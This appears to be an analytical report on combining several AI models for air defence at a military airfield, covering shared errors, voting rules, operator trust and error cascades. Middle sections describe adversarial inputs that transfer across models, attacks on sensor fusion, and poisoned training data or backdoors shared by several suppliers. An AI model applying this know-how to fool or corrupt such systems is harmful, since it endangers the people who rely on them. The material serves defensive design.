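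The share of questions that every model gets wrong limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' answers, such as a vote or a router (a program that decides which model should handle each question). If every model is wrong on 5% of questions, no vote or router can be right on more than 95%, because on the other 5% there is no right answer to pick. This limit doesn't apply to a monitor that blocks the output, because blocking doesn't require a right answer.

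All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The best single model scored 83.6%, and a router that always picked a model with the right answer, when there was one, would have scored 94.8%. Any smaller group of these models, such as a set of three, would have failed together on at least those 17 problems.

Researchers more often report the average correlation between pairs of models, but Chen proves that this average can't determine the all-wrong share when there are three or more models. Suppose three models each mislabel 5 objects out of 100, and any two of them have exactly 2 of these errors in common. In system A, all three models mislabel the same 2 objects. In system B, each pair mislabels a different 2 objects, and all three never mislabel the same object. The individual error rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both systems, but the all-wrong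 share is 2% in system A and zero in system B.

The example also shows that a high ceiling doesn't guarantee an accurate vote. If the only labels are "drone" and "not drone", a 2-out-of-3 vote is wrong on 2 objects in system A and on 6 in system B. In system B, at least one model is right about every object, but the vote makes more errors than any single model.

Estimates based on pairwise correlation tend to understate how often every model in a large pool is wrong. Statisticians commonly extend pairwise correlation to a whole pool by assuming a bell curve, which implies that the chance of every model failing keeps falling towards zero as the pool grows. But there may be some real questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose that 2% of questions are like this, and that each model also errs independently on enough of the others to bring its total error rate to 5%. Two models are then both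 wrong on 2.09% of questions, three are all wrong on 2.003%, and adding more models cannot bring the figure below 2%.

In Chen's mathematics data, all 67 models failed on 5.2% of problems, about 2.5 times the 2.1% that the bell-curve model predicted. (An earlier version of the analysis put the gap at about 32-fold, which Chen traced to using the wrong type of correlation.) The prediction is exact for two models and the gap widens as the pool grows, so the gap should be small for a buyer with three models.

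The format of the question made a large difference.

| Task | How models answered | Questions all models got wrong | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Free response | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| Harder mathematics | Free response | 13 of 298 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
| Competitive programming | Working code | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| Graduate-level science | Multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% (below 3%) |
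| Graduate-level science | Free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |

When Chen asked the 79 free-response science questions as multiple choice, at least one of the 52 models answered each question correctly. Guessing explains most of the difference from the free-response results. A model that doesn't know the answer still has about a one-in-four chance of picking it from four options. If all 52 models guessed independently, the chance that every one missed a given question would be about three in ten million. Without the options, a model has to produce the answer itself, and a guess is almost never right.

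An airfield classifier that chooses between drone, bird and aircraft is closer to a multiple-choice exam, while a written intelligence summary is closer to free response. But the near-zero share among 52 models doesn't apply to an airfield that runs only three, because three models guessing independently among three labels would all be wrong about 30% of the time.

Chen's study is a single-author preprint, and its counts are small, so the intervals are wide. In the free-response science test, a panel of five language models marked the answers. Their marks mostly matched, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that language models can give the same wrong mark.

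### Votes that lose to the best model

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* They gave 15 models from about a dozen developers 305 multiple-choice questions checked by legal experts. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

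Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help because the models fail together. Shared errors are surely part of the explanation, but the vote also gave equal weight to models of very different quality, and the weakest scored only 57.7%. The result doesn't show how a vote among the three or four strongest would have done. The comparison also slightly favours the best single model, because nobody knows which model that will be until the answers are marked.

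Chen found the same problem in much smaller groups. Across all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models, the majority vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on an easier mix. Weaker models often outvoted a stronger one that was right.

Combining models helped when they were about equally accurate. Chen chose six models of similar accuracy and compared groups of three different models with three separate answers from the best single model. The mixed groups scored 2.7 points higher on average, and they scored higher in all 60 data splits Chen tried. On mathematics problems, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

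Other studies also found only partial overlap. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five language models on 500 calculation problems. The correlation between models' results ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65, and no two models came close to failing on exactly the same problems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, cites work by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models made failures less correlated. The gain in reliability was less than half of what it would have been if the models had failed independently, and it depended far more on which models the researchers combined than on the programming language or the prompt.

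Adding a clearly weaker model to an equally weighted vote may therefore make a military system worse, even if that model fails on different inputs.

### Three models forecasting events

Predicting real events is more like intelligence analysis than taking an exam is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error on a question was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77.

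The models might have seen some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro removed the questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, about 27% of the total. The correlation hardly changed, at 0.78.

The 0.77 correlation may partly reflect events that nobody could have foreseen. Two forecasters who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, because their errors would be identical on every question. Spiro says that human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison is fair only if the human figures were calculated the same way.

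The shared bias is more worrying. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave an overestimate of about 11 points, because errors in the same direction don't cancel. An intelligence unit that asked three such models whether an attack was coming could get three overestimates and treat them as independent confirmation. These models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may have different biases.

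### Images, radar and infrared

Researchers noticed shared errors in image recognition years before the current language models appeared. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared 16 standard image classifiers with human observers and found that different networks erred on the same images more consistently than different people did. It warned that combining such networks might help less than hoped. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) found that networks trained without human labels failed on the same images as networks trained with them. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found an exception in classifiers built from image-generating models, which made errors unlike those of standard classifiers and more like those of people.

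The recent experiment most similar to the airfield case is in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026). They used a driving simulator to produce 2,000 images from a car's front camera and ran five detection models on them. They scored the results by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer that aren't there.

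The best single detector scored 0.588. Adding detectors one at a time, and keeping any object that at least half of them reported, gave scores of 0.580 with two detectors, 0.560 with three, 0.609 with four and 0.559 with five. The fifth detector was the weakest of the set. Only the combination of four beat the best single detector, and the gain was small.

Nagao and Machida also tested every pair from a larger set of seven detectors. Two versions of YOLO, a popular family of detectors, shared errors on up to about 16% of the objects and false detections in an average image. For the most complementary pair of unlike designs, the figure was about 7%. But that pair scored 0.551 when combined, below the 0.570 that one of the two detectors scored alone. The two detectors covered each other's errors well, but the rule for combining them couldn't identify which one was right.

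Nagao and Machida ran one YOLO model on up to five neighbouring camera views, and its combined score fell from 0.522 with one view to 0.374 with five. They scored every view against the objects visible from the centre camera, which is a harsh test of the other views. The result still shows that a second camera needs careful alignment before its detections can confirm those of the first.

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The models came from eight families, and those within a family had a common design and similar training. On about 20,000 questions, a vote weighted by accuracy scored 86.7%, compared with 86.3% for the best single model. At least one model was right on about 95% of the questions.

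The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. Bugaud calculates that the 17 models carried as much information as 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, depending on the set of questions. By a standard formula that Bugaud uses for families, three models whose errors correlate at 0.53 count as about 1.5 independent voters. Products from three suppliers would count as fewer if they all derived from one open model.

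On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but most of the votes went to a wrong answer. One family of models held 5 of the 17 votes. Bugaud tried combining each family's answers into a single vote. This corrected about a quarter of those questions but lost roughly as many correct answers elsewhere, because weak families counted as much as strong ones. A program trained on earlier questions to judge which answers to trust did better. On one benchmark it scored 66.5%, compared with 64.3% for the best single model and 64.0% for the ordinary weighted vote.

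There is less evidence on radar. Military analysts use synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path. Neural networks can classify the vehicles in these pictures. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on making such classifiers robust, explains that the pictures are noisy and low in contrast, so small disturbances disrupt the classifiers more than they disrupt classifiers for ordinary photographs. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) argues that the pictures also contain so little information that networks rely too heavily on the background around a target.

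Two suppliers could easily share this weakness. If both trained on pictures of the same vehicles in the same fields, both classifiers might have learned to recognise the fields instead of the vehicles. It is hard to find published counts of how often two radar classifiers fail together on ordinary inputs, or how often a radar classifier and a camera do. Systems using different sensors plausibly fail on different objects, which would make redundancy more effective, but an armed force would have to measure this on its own equipment.

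### Why separately built models make the same mistakes

Shared training data is the cause of joint failures with the best experimental support, although the experiment used older image networks. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), researchers trained one network design on two very different datasets. The resulting networks generally shared fewer errors than two different designs trained on the same dataset. The researchers suggest that any sufficiently flexible network will learn a dataset's shortcuts, which are cues that happen to predict the right label. For example, if most photographs of drones in a dataset show clear sky, networks of any design may learn to expect clear sky around a drone.

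Outside researchers can rarely repeat this experiment on commercial language models because they can't retrain them. Spiro notes that all the major developers train on large parts of the public internet. Developers also adjust their models according to which answers people prefer, and Spiro suggests that this may make different models behave similarly.

**Shared base models** are a more direct cause. A company can take an existing model, train it further and sell the result under another name. Kim and colleagues found that two Meta models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, which is consistent with one having been built from the other. A buyer would expect some similarity between two Meta models, but a common base is harder to spot when the brands differ.

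A developer can also **train a model on another model's outputs**, a practice called distillation. The new model then learns some of the other model's mistakes along with its skills. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists distillation, common bases and overlapping training data as reasons to treat different vendor names as only weak evidence that models are independent. Distillation or a common base could explain the near-identical errors of the Google and Writer models, but this is speculation.

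Some **questions are hard for every model**, however each was built. Manrique and colleagues looked at the ten legal questions that the fewest models got right. Two asked about an official resolution that nobody had given the models, and one concerned a court ruling from after their training. On others, the right answer was "none" or "both", but the models tended to choose a concrete option. At the airfield, a drone that first flew last week would be hard in the same way, and adding another model trained on last year's photographs would not supply the missing information.

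Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributes. The features that Kim and colleagues recorded, including company, architecture and accuracy, explain between 34% and 62% of the variation in how often pairs of models agree on errors. Their finding that accurate models also share wrong answers is evidence that ability itself makes models more alike. Manrique and colleagues conclude that ability matters more than the vendor, because Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. This evidence is weaker because they compared all answers, including right ones, and two accurate models will often agree because both are right.

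### Inputs made to fool several models

The failure rates above come from inputs that nobody designed to cause errors. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered, often in a way a person would barely notice, to make a model give the wrong output.

Inputs made to fool one model often transfer, meaning that they fool other models too. This probably happens for the same reason as ordinary shared errors. If two models rely on the same cues, disturbing those cues affects both. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a report for the US Air Force, warns that attackers can develop an attack on a more accessible model and then use it on the real target. A buyer who takes several models from the open market may therefore give the enemy several models to practise on, unless the military versions differ substantially from the public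 ones.

Attacks designed for one AI model vary in how well they work on others. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulated physical attacks on radar-image classifiers and tested each attack on models it hadn't been designed for. One attack worked better on a different model than on the original, but others lost much of their effect, and some classifiers were more resistant than others. A second model can therefore help, but only if it resists the attack, and a defender can't assume it will just because its design is different.

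Attackers can also design inputs to fool several models at once. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), researchers developed altered images against pairs of image classifiers and tested them on others. The images also fooled classifiers trained to resist such attacks. The average performance of an ensemble (a group of models whose outputs are combined) is therefore a poor guide to its performance under attack. An enemy who knows roughly which kinds of model are voting may send inputs that defeat most of them.

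Using different sensors makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes an attack on detectors that combine visible and infrared images. The attack fooled three types of detector on four sets of test images, and did the most damage to those that depended on the two images lining up exactly. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving vehicles, concludes that combining sensors creates new weaknesses in the step that joins their data, and that researchers have studied attacks on this step much less than attacks on single sensors.

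Both works concern systems that merge data from several sensors to reach one result. The airfield's radar classifier and image models run separately, and the operator compares their labels afterwards, so there is no merging step to attack. An enemy would have to deceive each sensor in a compatible way, or cause a mismatch and hope the operator resolves it wrongly.

Developers can defend a model against altered inputs by including such inputs in its training data, a method called adversarial training. *ARMOR* describes this as particularly effective for radar classifiers, though it often requires a larger network that takes more computing to run. The National Academies found that models that resist attacks better often perform worse on ordinary inputs, and that defences built against known attacks don't stop new ones.

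It is also unclear how many laboratory attacks would work in the field. The National Academies thought that attacks requiring free access to a model were unlikely to be practical against well-protected Air Force systems, and that standard test image sets were inadequate for simulating an operational attack. But they also warned that attacks can transfer between models, so an attacker may need free access only to a similar model. None of the 2025 and 2026 works discussed here tested a vote among military models from different vendors against an enemy who had prepared for it, so any claim that using several vendors makes such a system resistant to attack is untested.

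### One corrupted dataset or sensor

An attacker who can corrupt something all the models depend on, such as training data, doesn't need an attack that transfers from one model to another. The National Academies warn that manipulation of openly available datasets can be hard to detect, even when a developer adds its own military data. If three suppliers train on the same corrupted images, all three models may learn the same errors. Open-source software used in several suppliers' products carries a similar risk.

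The hardest form of training-data corruption to find is a backdoor, in which a model learns to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal it because the trigger isn't in the test set, and the National Academies consider it intractable to test for every possible trigger. Comparing models wouldn't reveal a shared backdoor either, since all of them would change their answers together.

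Updates can introduce new shared failures after a system enters service. Suppose the airfield sends its recordings to all three suppliers for retraining. An enemy can choose what to fly past the sensors, and so control part of the data used to retrain every model. Someone who corrupts the test data could also hide the damage by preventing proper tests of the scenarios that matter.

The National Academies recommend restricting access to training data, test data and models throughout their life cycles. They also recommend monitoring for abnormal behaviour while the system runs, and suggest that testers simulate a backdoor attack to check whether the monitor detects it. For the airfield, such a monitor would work best if it depended on none of the shared data. It could, for example, apply a simple rule about how fast a quadcopter can fly. The National Academies' 2023 report does not estimate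 how often such corruption happens.

An attack on a shared sensor, or an ordinary fault in it, can also affect every model that uses it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks to robots and vehicles, describes an experiment on a system that combined a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Delaying the lidar data by a single frame, without altering the measurements, cut the system's score for detecting objects by 88.5%.

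Designers can reduce this dependence. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) introduces a component that lets a camera-and-lidar detector keep working when one of the two sensors is missing or corrupted. It substantially outperformed earlier methods on a set of simulated sensor faults and bad weather. The component helps only if the other sensor still works, so it can't help two image models that share one camera.

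## What happens when the models disagree?

Even models that share many of their errors will sometimes label the same object differently, so the designer must decide in advance how the system will respond. With two equally good models, a voting rule that reduces false alarms increases missed detections, and vice versa. Adding a third model eases this trade-off but creates new problems, such as three different answers or a vote that arrives too late.

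### Choosing which error to accept

Suppose each of the airfield's models classifies objects as hostile or friendly. Each one wrongly labels 5% of friendly objects as hostile and misses 10% of hostile ones, and the models' errors are independent.

Suppose two models each have a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alert rate, and their errors are independent. If either model can trigger an alert, the miss rate falls to 1% (10% × 10%), but the false-alert rate rises to 9.75% (100% − 95% × 95%). Requiring both models to agree lowers the false-alert rate to 0.25% (5% × 5%) but raises the miss rate to 19% (100% − 90% × 90%).

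| Rule | Friendly objects called hostile | Hostile objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 5% | 10% |
| Either of two | 9.75% | 1% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 19% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0125% | 27.1% |

Only the 2-out-of-3 rule beats a single model on both counts.

Hostile objects are usually rare, so even a low false-alert rate can produce more false alerts than real ones. In a month with 1,000 friendly objects and 10 hostile ones, the either-of-two rule produces about 98 false alerts and 10 real ones. The both-must-agree rule produces two or three false alerts and eight real ones, but misses two hostile objects.

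A false warning wastes a few minutes, but a missed drone may reach the fuel store, so one model's detection should usually be enough for a warning. Firing can't be undone, so it needs a stricter rule, under which two or three models must agree and a person must give permission. The post can apply both rules to the same outputs. A single detection sounds the alarm and points a better camera at the object, but the operator receives a request to fire only if the models agree.

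A crew that has run for shelter nine times because gulls triggered a warning may respond more slowly to the tenth. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how this happens when designers set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything. Most of the alarms then turn out to be false, and operators start to respond slowly or not at all.

Operators may also misjudge how often an alarm is wrong. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports an experiment with an automated target recognition system. People who knew its false-alarm rate trusted it more, but they trusted a version with many false alarms as much as one with few.

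All the figures in the table assume that the models make errors independently, which makes the strict rule look better than it is. If two models each have a 5% false-alert rate, the rates under the strict rule (both must agree) and the loose rule (either is enough) always add up to 10%. If both models find the same objects hard, as in the earlier example, the strict rule's rate rises from 0.25% to 1.69%, while the loose rule's falls only from 9.75% to 8.31%.

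Buyers therefore need to know how far the models' errors overlap before they choose a voting rule. Nagao and Machida point out that the usual accuracy score for object detectors can't help, because calculating it for a group requires choosing a rule first. They propose measuring how well the detectors cover one another's errors. Across their groups of three, this measure correlated with accuracy at 0.72 when any one detector's report was enough, 0.61 under a majority rule and 0.41 when all three had to agree. Coverage matters less under the strictest rule because a correct detection is discarded if any one model misses it.

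### A voter tested on two networks in 2020

In an early experiment, Doran and Reif (2020) tested the both-must-agree rule on real neural networks in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*. They trained simplified networks on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Some networks were fully connected, and others were convolutional, a design that suits images better. A voter accepted a digit only if both networks in a pair gave the same answer, and otherwise returned "undecided".

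| Networks | Right answer accepted (true positive) | Wrong answer accepted (false positive) | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, alone | 98.40% | 1.60% | – |
| Convolutional, alone | 99.58% | 0.42% | – |
| One of each design | 98.23% | 0.19% | 1.58% |
| Two fully connected | 98.15% | 1.12% | 0.73% |
| Two convolutional | 99.46% | 0.24% | 0.30% |

A pair of models gives a false positive only when both make the same error. The mixed pair let through fewer than half as many wrong answers as the convolutional network alone. But the published rates imply that the voter stopped errors on 0.23% of the images and withheld the convolutional network's right answers on 1.35%, or about six right answers withheld for every error stopped.

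The networks in the mixed pair gave the same wrong digit on 0.19% of images, about 28 times the rate at which both would have been wrong if they had failed independently (about 0.007%). The two fully connected networks, which differed only in the precision of their internal calculations, made identical errors on 1.12% of images, so the voter missed about 70% of the errors that either one made.

Doran and Reif judged that redundancy had reduced dangerous errors "with limited success". Their networks and task were tiny by current standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

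### Ties, late answers and refusals

Most neural classifiers have no "don't know" output, so the designer has to decide what happens when the vote has no winner. Otherwise, the software may contain a tie-breaking rule that nobody chose. In Doran and Reif's fully connected network, when two digits had the same score, the output was the one that came first. If an airfield voter broke ties alphabetically, it would report a three-way split between "aircraft", "bird" and "drone" as "aircraft".

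When the models' vote is tied, it is better to report the tie. *Theoretical Aspects of a Design Method for Programmable NMR Voters* (2015) describes a hardware voter that outputs the value with the most support and the number of inputs that differ from it. A separate signal shows when several values are tied, so the rest of the system can treat a tie differently from a 3–0 vote.

Reducing the question to "drone" or "not drone" guarantees a majority among three models, but it can hide a disagreement. If one model labels the object a bird, another an aircraft and the third a drone, the majority result is "not drone", even though the first two labels are incompatible.

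**Models can give the same answer in different words.** One language model may write "small quadcopter" and another "multirotor UAV", and a program that compares text will count this as a disagreement. The simplest remedy is to make every model choose from one fixed list of labels. Another language model could judge whether two free-text answers mean the same thing, but it would add its own errors, perhaps the same ones the compared models make.

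When models output numbers, the voter needs a tolerance for treating them as equal, but a tolerance may not settle which outputs agree. If the voter treats speeds within 10 metres a second of each other as equal, 50 matches 58 and 58 matches 66, but 50 doesn't match 66. The designer has to decide whether these count as three votes for one speed.

**Confidence scores may not be comparable.** One model might be right 95% of the time when its score is 0.9, and another only 70%. If the voter adds up the scores, the overconfident model gets too much influence. Testers can correct this by running both models on the same labelled inputs and converting each score into the share of answers that were right at that score. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) proposes a related method for self-driving cars, weighting each vote by the model's confidence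 and reliability.

Doran and Reif added together the scores from pairs of convolutional networks. The pairs identified the right digit in 99.63% to 99.66% of images, slightly more than the best single network. But adding scores always produces an answer, so the voter could no longer return "undecided". When the decision is whether to fire, losing that option probably matters more than gaining a twentieth of a percentage point in accuracy.

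**A late answer changes the voting rule**, and the crew may not notice. If the third model answers too late and the voter still needs two "hostile" votes, the other two models must agree, and the miss rate rises from 2.8% to 19%. If the voter instead counts the missing answer as "hostile", either remaining model can trigger an alert, and the false-alert rate rises from 0.725% to 9.75%.

*Voting Framework for Distributed Real-Time Ethernet based Dependable and Safe Systems* (Doran, 2020) describes a way to handle disagreement between industrial sensors. The framework checks whether each sensor responds on time and behaves normally, then whether its data are plausible, before taking a vote. It can also check whether the result of the vote is plausible. A sensor that fails a check goes on a "bad" list and triggers an error report. It can return after working normally for a period, or move to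 an "unusable" list until maintenance staff deal with it. The prototype used three laser distance sensors, not AI models, but the same checks could precede a vote between models.

**A model may decline the task.** A developer might, for example, have trained a language model not to help choose targets. A refusal affects the vote in the same way as a late answer, but refusals are less random. A model that declines questions about weapons may do so nearly every time, leaving only two models to vote on them. If all the developers set similar limits, no models may be left to vote. The voting system also has to recognise refusals, because a refusal written as a paragraph with no threat label can look like an all-clear.

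### Why handing over to a person may not be safe

Engineers often deal with disagreement by moving the system to a safe state, where it can do no harm. This can be simple in a factory. Doran and Reif mention a monitoring system that must switch a machine off within 10 microseconds. If it does so by mistake, the factory only loses production time.

Air defence often has no safe state to fall back on, because the drone keeps coming if the guns stop. Stopping and handing over to a person is safe only if the person has enough time and information to do better than the models. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers two kilometres in 40 seconds. If the voter waits 10 seconds for a late model and the operator studies the object for 20, only 10 seconds remain to get permission and act.

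Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that a late human override is the least trustworthy way to fix an algorithm's errors in combat, because time is short, information is incomplete and decisions are often irreversible. This is probably right when the operator has only the same unclear information as the models, but it is less convincing when the operator has additional information.

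People make the same kinds of mistake without AI. On 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters came down over Kuwait in what US Central Command called an apparent friendly-fire incident. All six crew members survived. NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives* noted that Gulf states were under missile attack at the time, and that missing a real strike could have let it succeed. Up in the Sky's *Drie Amerikaanse F-15’s verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had probably misidentified the jets, although investigators were also looking at ground-based systems.

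In September 2025, soldiers guarding Ukrainian pilots in Denmark fired at what they thought was a drone. According to Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*, the Danish military later admitted that an airliner may have been passing at the time. Neither account mentions AI models.

A designer can make the handover less dangerous by choosing a default response to each kind of disagreement. At the airfield, the system could respond to a split vote by sounding the alarm, sending people to shelter and keeping the camera on the object while the operator decides whether to fire. If a threat is too fast for the operator to decide, a commander has to choose beforehand which error to accept. The rule for firing could be stricter when friendly aircraft are due and looser during an attack.

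### How operators respond to agreement and conflict

It is hard to find published experiments in which soldiers or pilots take advice from several AI models at once. The most relevant recent evidence comes from civilians and suggests that people give too much weight to agreement among the models.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people in Japan advice from standard AI panels or human-like ones. In the main experiment, 260 of them had one, three or five standard AI advisers. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want a second meeting. They answered first, saw the advice and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

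In two of the three tasks, accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one. On the income task, for example, it rose from about 70.6% to 73.7%. Five advisers gave no significant improvement over one in any task.

Participants were much more likely to change their answers when the advisers all agreed. On the income task, participants whose first answer differed from the majority of three advisers switched 84% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 44% of the time when it was split. When participants were right and the majority was wrong, they kept their own answer 21% of the time against a unanimous panel and 60% of the time against a split one.

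When one of five advisers disagreed with the rest, people were noticeably less likely to follow the majority in two of the three tasks. When the split was 3–2, people were less confident, and the advice no longer improved their accuracy in any task.

Trusting a unanimous panel was partly reasonable in this experiment, because unanimous advice was more often right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment without that link between agreement and accuracy. The researchers asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used cars were overpriced. An AI system gave overall advice, and some participants also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed.

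Seeing the assessments agree still persuaded people. They followed correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Seeing the assessments conflict made almost no difference, and people rejected wrong advice about 46% of the time whether or not they saw the conflict.

Both assessments came from the same underlying model, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. The same would largely be true for an operator who sees matching labels from two models with a common base. The experiment can't show whether people would learn to use disagreement if it did predict errors, because participants never found out whether they were right.

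Disagreement between models can also make people ignore good advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with suggestions from several AI systems. They switched more readily and scored higher when the systems agreed, and underused the suggestions when the systems disagreed.

Military studies have mostly tested one AI adviser. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving each answer, the cadets usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change it. They switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the easier trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. The researchers also recorded the cadets as rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, about the same as the public. That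 figure probably overstates their distrust, because the number of trials suggests it includes cadets whose first answer already matched the advice.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) also found reluctance to follow AI when it tested a replica of a real targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were strongly averse to the system's advice, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the advice reduced this aversion.

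Distrusting a system can be as deadly as trusting it. Kahn and colleagues recall that the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

The closest military experiment on conflicting advice, *Differences in Trust Between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, had 126 participants choose the safest route for a simulated convoy with advice from an automated tool and a human. They trusted the tool less as their workload rose, and trusted the human adviser more as the risk seemed to grow. A busy operator who gets conflicting labels during an attack may therefore turn to a colleague. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave simultaneous advice from an automated aid and a supposed human to people screening X-ray images, who often disregarded both (*Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated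 advisors*).

Cadets who resist one AI adviser might also resist three that agree, or they might defer to them as the civilians did. Nobody appears to have tested this. Until someone does, an armed force shouldn't assume that its training against automation bias also keeps people from trusting AI advisers too much when the advisers agree with each other.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the models' separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict implies about reliability. At the airfield, the screen could show one label when the models agree, and a prominent warning with the different labels when they don't. Operators would then not see a persuasive row of three matching answers. Whether the warning would change what operators do still needs to be tested.

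### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between models is a useful warning for operators. Suppose two models answer only "drone" or "not drone", and each is wrong 5% of the time. When they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so each model's chance of being wrong rises from 5% to 50%. Operators don't need to know the right answer to get this warning, so it works in the field as well as in a test. Even when it comes too late to help, the crew can record the object and send it to the testers as an example of a hard case for the models.

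Agreement is less informative than disagreement, and how informative it is depends on how often the models fail together. If the two models fail independently, they disagree on 9.5% of objects, and when they agree they are wrong 0.28% of the time. If the same objects are hard for both models, and both are wrong on 1.69% of objects, they disagree on 6.6%, and when they agree they are wrong 1.8% of the time. The crew would probably prefer the second pair because it disagrees less often, but when its models agree, they are more than six times as likely to be wrong.

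If the models always fail together, they never disagree, and their shared answer is wrong 5% of the time. When all three airfield models label an unfamiliar fixed-wing drone as an aircraft, the operator gets no warning. Only information from outside the models, such as a flight schedule with no aircraft due, would give the operator a reason to doubt them.

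## How does one model's error spread to others?

When the airfield's models work side by side, a wrong label from one appears next to the labels from the others. When they work in a chain, the next model takes the wrong label as its input, and the person who sees the final result may have nothing left to compare it with.

### One false detection, step by step

Suppose the airfield's system has five steps, and late one afternoon the sun catches a power line two kilometres away. Nothing is flying there.

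An image detector searches each video frame for flying objects. It gives a flash a score of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The software keeps anything above 0.5, so it draws a box around the flash and passes the box on without the score. Without the score, the next program can't distinguish this borderline detection from a clear one, so it treats the flash as an object.

That program is a tracker, which links boxes from successive frames into a path. To filter out false detections, it starts a path only if at least three of five frames contain a box. If the detector had a 5% chance of a false detection in each frame, independently of the others, false detections would start a path in only about 0.12% of five-frame sets. But the flash lasts for several seconds and causes a false detection in every frame. It also jumps along the wire as the light shifts, and the tracker records the jumps as an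 object moving at 40 metres a second. The tracker's output no longer indicates any uncertainty about whether the boxes belong to one object, or to any object at all.

The classifier receives the path and a blurred cut-out from the video. Its designers gave it no label for "nothing there", so it has to choose between drone, bird and aircraft. The speed is too high for a gull and the blur too small for an aircraft, so it outputs "drone" with 90% confidence. That figure applies only if there is an object. If only 30% of such paths come from real objects, the chance that this one is a drone is 27% (0.3 × 0.9). No program in the chain calculates the 30%, so the next program receives only the 90%.

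A language model then summarises the record as "A fast drone is approaching from the west", which also leaves out the 90%. The last program ranks threats by speed and by distance from the fuel store, so it places the supposed drone above a real one that is flying more slowly. The commander sees only a name at the top of a list and has 50 seconds before the supposed drone arrives, too little time to trace the entry back through four programs to a flash of light.

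After the detector's mistake, every later program handled its input as designed. Testing each program separately on correct inputs would therefore not reveal the problem. The designers could reduce the problem by passing the detector's score and the original image to every later program, giving the classifier a "nothing there" label, and making the language model fill in a fixed form that includes the probability.

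### Counting the same evidence twice

An error can also become more convincing when several models repeat it. Suppose 10% of the objects near the airfield are hostile, so the odds that a new object is hostile are 1 to 9. The radar then reports an echo that a hostile object is eight times as likely to produce as a friendly one. By Bayes' rule, the report multiplies the odds by eight, raising them to 8 to 9, or a 47% chance that the object is hostile.

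Suppose two language models read this radar report, and each writes that the object looks hostile. If the program that combines their outputs treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by eight twice, giving 64 to 9, and the screen shows an 88% chance that the object is hostile. A third model repeating the report would raise the figure to 98%, although the only evidence is still one radar echo.

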